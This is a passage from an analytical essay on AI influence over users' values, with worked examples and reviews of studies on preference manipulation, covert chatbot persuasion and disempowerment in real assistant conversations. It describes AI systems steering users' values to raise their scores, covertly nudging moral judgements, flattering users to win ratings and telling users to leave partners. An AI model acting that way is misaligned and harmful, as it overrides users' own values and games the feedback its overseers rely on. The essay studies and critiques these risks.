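Owen starts with *f* = 0.7. The assistant can help him make friends, which gives him 8 units of friendship and 3 of ease and leaves *f* unchanged. Or it can steer him towards long, pleasant conversations with itself, which gives him 2 units of friendship and 9 of ease and lowers *f* to 0.2. Suppose also that idealising Owen, by giving him full information, raises *f* by 0.05, whatever its current value.

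| Whose preferences set the score? | Helping | Steering | The assistant should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen's at the start | 6.5 | 4.1 | Help |
| Owen's at the end | 6.5 | 7.6 | Steer |
| Idealised Owen's, starting from Owen at the start | 6.75 | 3.75 | Help |
| Idealised Owen's, starting from Owen at the end | 6.75 | 7.25 | Steer |

Idealising Owen protects him only if it starts from Owen as he was before the assistant influenced him. If it starts from Owen as he is now, information would have to bring *f* back above about 0.32 to remove the advantage of steering him. Brandt hoped that facts could undo conditioning in this way, but he accepted that they sometimes fail.

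If the assistant steers Owen, he later values his life at 7.6 and thinks a life with more friends would have been worth 4.0. If it helps him instead, he values his life at 6.5 and the life he avoided at 4.1. Both treatments are self-ratifying, so we can't tell them apart by asking him afterwards whether he is glad.

An AI can steer people's values without anyone intending it to. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. If the AI adds up his ratings as he gives them and plans at least three steps ahead, it gains from converting him.

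Making the AI more short-sighted would remove that incentive but could create others. Clickbait pleases a user immediately but damages his trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead has an incentive to use it. But Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with one irreversible change of preferences, that an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the changed person's ratings allow a higher average score than the original person's ever could.

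### Five minutes with a chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a real chatbot can shift moral judgements. The study recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and excluded one whose data were incomplete. Participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), including a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class and a manager promoting a relative who performs badly.

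Participants rated each act, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the rating without saying so. It encouraged leniency if the first rating was above 5, strictness if it was below 5, and one or the other at random if it was exactly 5. For the other four acts, a control chatbot discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Forty-seven participants rated all the acts once more 14 to 16 days later.

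| Condition | Before | After the chat | At follow-up | Reported effect size after the chat | Reported effect size at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encouraged strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 1.58 | 2.27 |
| Chatbot encouraged leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 | No significant change | No significant change |

These averages come from the 26 participants who had both kinds of persuasive chat. Among all 47, encouragement towards leniency lowered the average from 7.48 to 6.98, and the average at follow-up was 6.81.

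The effect sizes are given as Cohen's *d*, a difference measured in standard deviations. The abstract gives the largest as 2.07 instead of 2.27. Researchers calculate *d* in several ways, and dividing the follow-up changes by the typical spread of ratings between participants gives only about 0.95 for strictness and 0.53 for leniency. On the nine-point scale, ratings rose by about a point and a half in one direction and fell by about half a point in the other. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either direction.

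The evidence for an immediate effect is better than the evidence for a lasting one. The chatbot always encouraged leniency on acts that participants had first rated high and strictness on acts they had rated low, so some ratings might have drifted towards the middle anyway. Teng and colleagues checked this against control acts with similarly high or low first ratings. During the chat, only the ratings that the chatbot targeted changed. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell too, while the targeted ones stayed roughly where the chat had left them. Some of the fall in the targeted ratings might therefore have happened without the chatbot.

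Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them, and the researchers do not report asking participants whether they had suspected anything.

The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot changed anyone's basic desires. A participant may think better of the manager after considering the pressure he was under, and still care about fairness as much as before. Nobody measured what participants wanted for its own sake, how they wanted to live or what they did afterwards. The chatbot hardly changed even their views on how severely the wrongdoers should be punished. Encouraging leniency had no significant effect on those views, and encouraging strictness had one only at follow-up. Teng and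 colleagues point out that they told the chatbot to target immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgement.

The method was also very different from the recitation and lost sleep that changed Bridget. The chatbot encouraged strictness by asking about irreversible harm and the duties of a person's role, and leniency by asking about motives, pressure and whether the harm could be repaired. All of these considerations can be relevant, but each participant's first rating determined which set the chatbot emphasised. An idealisation procedure would supply both sets, which might undo much of the effect. The procedure would be less likely to help someone whose assistant had spent years changing what he cared about.

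### Value judgements in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such influence in ordinary use. They sampled 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 and, to protect users' privacy, had automated classifiers read them. One model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the remaining 110,233.

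The study counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's own values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. For value judgements, this potential arises when a user hands moral questions over to the AI, whose values could then override hers.

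Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort users' value judgements. In 7,883, or about 0.5 per cent of the sample, the potential was moderate or severe. In these conversations, Claude often judged people in the user's life. In one group of severe cases, users repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulating them or whether they had behaved well. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, and the users seldom argued. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions.

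Under its instructions, the classifier distinguishes clarifying a user's values from distorting them by where a value came from. If someone asks whether to leave a partner who doesn't share her hobby, an AI that asks what matters most to her in the relationship is helping her clarify her values. If a student wants to study art and his parents want him to study engineering, an AI that firmly tells him to obey them creates moderate potential for distortion in a single reply. Recommending a job to someone because she has said she values stability follows her values, but recommending it because it pays more introduces a new one, unless she has already said that pay comes first.

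This distinction makes sense for most users, since it stops an assistant from quietly substituting its own priorities for theirs. But it gives odd results for Bridget at thirty-nine. Under the instructions, an AI does not distort a user's values if it only validates judgements she has already made. An assistant that agreed with Bridget every evening that a good sister puts her brother first would not be flagged. One that told her she deserved a life of her own would be making a value judgement on her behalf, and if it did so often or firmly enough, the classifier would flag it.

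Sharma and colleagues describe values as something that "each person must discover for themselves". An assistant that acted on this view might ask Bridget what matters most to her, and she would say her brother's comfort. The question is still worth asking, because she might mention something her parents failed to suppress. If she doesn't, the assistant has helped her discover a value that her parents instilled in her.

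### Harm that nobody regrets

Sharma and colleagues also looked for cases of actual distortion. For value judgements, they required evidence that the user had adopted a value or moral stance from the conversation and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. They found no such case in the main sample.

They used a different test for beliefs. A conversation counted as distortion if what the AI told the user led him to adopt a false belief or hold one more firmly, whether or not he later regretted it. This happened in 0.048 per cent of conversations. Most of these users went on believing the falsehood, so a test that required regret would have missed most cases.

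The difference arises because, as Noggle observed, desires have no test comparable to the truth of a belief. A researcher can check a user's belief that his neighbours are spying on him against the facts, but she can't do the same for a user's new conviction that he owes his family nothing, so the study relies on the user to object. The classifier's instructions treat it as a sign of legitimate development if a user has pushed back, reached a view that feels integrated and taken ownership of it. But the converted Bridget would also say that obedience is truly her own value and that she resisted it at first.

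Sharma and colleagues stress that distortion may have occurred even where they found no regret. They examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed regret that a user expressed to a friend or in another chat. People can also "lose themselves" in a relationship for years before they realise it. Following users for longer would catch such delayed regret, but not if the influence also removed the concerns that would give rise to it. After steering, Owen no longer cares enough about friendship to miss it. A regret test is therefore most likely to detect conditioning that was incomplete or wore off.

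Developers who train on users' ratings face the same difficulty. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The rate was below average for conversations in which value judgements had actually been distorted, but the study's definition of actual distortion includes only cases that users regretted.

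The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that guides training by predicting which replies people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each and let the preference model choose among them. Its choices did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. Training with that model would not strongly encourage disempowerment or reliably remove it.

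### Endorsement at the end

*Constructive Alignment*, the January 2026 workshop paper on how conversations shape preferences, accepts that AI systems will influence what people want and tries to limit how they do it. Under its proposal, an AI tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy several constraints. One of them is reflective endorsement:

> J<sub>refl</sub>(τ) = D<sub>refl</sub>(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>refl</sub>

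Here τ is the whole course of the interaction, and θ<sub>T</sub> is the person's preferences at the end. D<sub>refl</sub> measures how dissatisfied she would then be with what had happened, and is high if she would judge some readily available alternative better. The constraint requires this dissatisfaction, J<sub>refl</sub>, to stay within a tolerance, ε<sub>refl</sub>.

For Owen, we can define D<sub>refl</sub> as the amount by which the other life is better than the one he has, according to his final weights. Steering that lowers *f* to 0.2 leaves him with no dissatisfaction, so it passes even if the tolerance is zero. Suppose instead that the assistant gave him the same life but lowered *f* only to 0.6. He would value that life at 4.8 and the life with friends at 6.0, so his dissatisfaction would be 1.2. The constraint can therefore block weaker steering while allowing any steering that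 lowers *f* to 0.5 or below.

The paper mentions that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. This would catch an assistant that lowered *f* slowly, because Owen would object on the way down, but a quick conversion could still avoid it. The other four constraints therefore have to do most of the work:

- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
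- *Bounded influence* limits how far her preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention by the AI.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids an AI to increase, on average, the factual errors that affect her preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* tells the AI to keep her options open when its estimate of her preferences is uncertain, or when those preferences conflict or are unstable.

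Suppose that one assistant leads Bridget at thirty-nine through a year like the one in the community, and another helps her to want a life of her own. With her life without any AI as the baseline, the constraints would probably treat them as follows:

| Constraint | The community's year | Learning to want a life of her own |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective endorsement | Allows it, because she ends up grateful | Allows it, if she ends up glad |
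| Inner coherence | Blocks it only if she is badly torn along the way | Blocks it only if she is badly torn along the way |
| Bounded influence | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Epistemic integrity | Allows it, because the doctrine makes no false factual claim | Allows it |
| Empowerment | May block it, because it leaves her with only one aim | Allows it |

Bounded influence is the most effective protection against conditioning. If it kept *f* within 0.1 of its baseline value of 0.7, the assistant could not push Owen's *f* below 0.6. The paper describes this as a limit on how fast preferences may change as well as on how much, but its formula caps the distance from the baseline at every moment, so it would also stop a series of small steps like Ola's retreats. That protection depends on keeping the original baseline. If designers recalculated it each month from Owen's latest preferences, the assistant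 could shift *f* by up to another 0.1 each time.

The same limit also blocks large improvements. A man might have been isolated for so long that he gives friendship a weight of only 0.2. An assistant that raised it to 0.7 would move him as far as steering moves Owen, and the distance alone doesn't show which of them is better off. *Constructive Alignment* admits that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. It also suggests that an educational AI could use a human tutor as its baseline, but then whoever chose Bridget's tutor would largely decide which changes in her were allowed.

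Empowerment distinguishes Bridget's two assistants better. However, it favours a person who can still change her mind over one who has settled on a single aim. That is a modest view about how people should live, but a religious order might reject it. Empowerment also applies mainly when a person's preferences are uncertain, conflicting or unstable, and Bridget's are none of these until someone starts to change them. An assistant that goes on helping her serve has little reason to keep other options open, because her parents succeeded in removing her doubts.

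### Before, after, both or neither

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences to use when scoring an AI, and find a serious fault in each. Using the preferences a person had before the interaction protects Owen, but it can lock people into attitudes they would otherwise outgrow. Their example is Charlie, who initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later.

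This standpoint also does not always prevent an AI from changing someone. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would urge him into that life and keep him there.

Scoring an AI by the preferences a person has *after* the interaction lets him learn from experience, but it also rewards the AI for changing him. Carroll and colleagues think that training chatbots on human feedback resembles this approach, because people compare replies after reading them. A chatbot can then earn a good rating by flattering people or hiding information from them.

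A cautious designer might require both the earlier and the later person to agree. One of the eight proposals allows an AI to act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as if the AI had done nothing. Suppose that without the assistant, Owen would have 5 units of friendship and 5 of ease, a life worth 5 whatever the value of *f*. The rule forbids steering him, because Owen at the start rates the result at 4.1. But it also forbids helping him make friends, because the Owen whom steering would have produced rates that life at 4.0. Because the assistant could manipulate Owen, the preferences he would have after manipulation can rule out the help he asked for, so the assistant may not act.

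The remaining option is to use neither standpoint. A designer could score the AI by the preferences a person would have developed without it. The AI would then gain nothing by changing her preferences, but the designer would also give up on helping her grow in ways she would not have managed alone, and the effects of Bridget's upbringing on her preferences would remain. Or the designer could select one privileged set of preferences, as Carroll and colleagues take CEV to do, and would then have to defend that choice.

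We can't make this choice from Bob's ratings alone. Carroll and colleagues observe that the AI's influence can seem desirable if we change the story behind the ratings. If the AI had introduced him to a sport he hated at first and then loved, we might be glad that it persisted.

The most defensible approach for a designer seems to be using the earlier and later standpoints for different purposes. The preferences a person has before the interaction can limit how an assistant tries to change her without being asked. Her later regret about a change is a reason to stop making it, but her later gratitude shouldn't count as permission. Under this rule, an assistant would help Owen make friends and would not steer him. If he asked for help becoming happier alone, the assistant could help, because he would have chosen that aim himself.

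The same assistant would help Bridget keep house and answer her questions honestly. Its designer can believe that service isn't good for her, as long as he thinks the assistant shouldn't try to convert her because of that belief. Similarly, Martin could hold that belief without being entitled to interfere.

Even this rule requires a time before the influence began. Owen was an adult when he started using his assistant, so his earlier preferences can serve as a reference point. A child who talks to an assistant from the age of three has no such preferences to return to, and the assistant's designers would have to decide which other upbringing to compare hers with.
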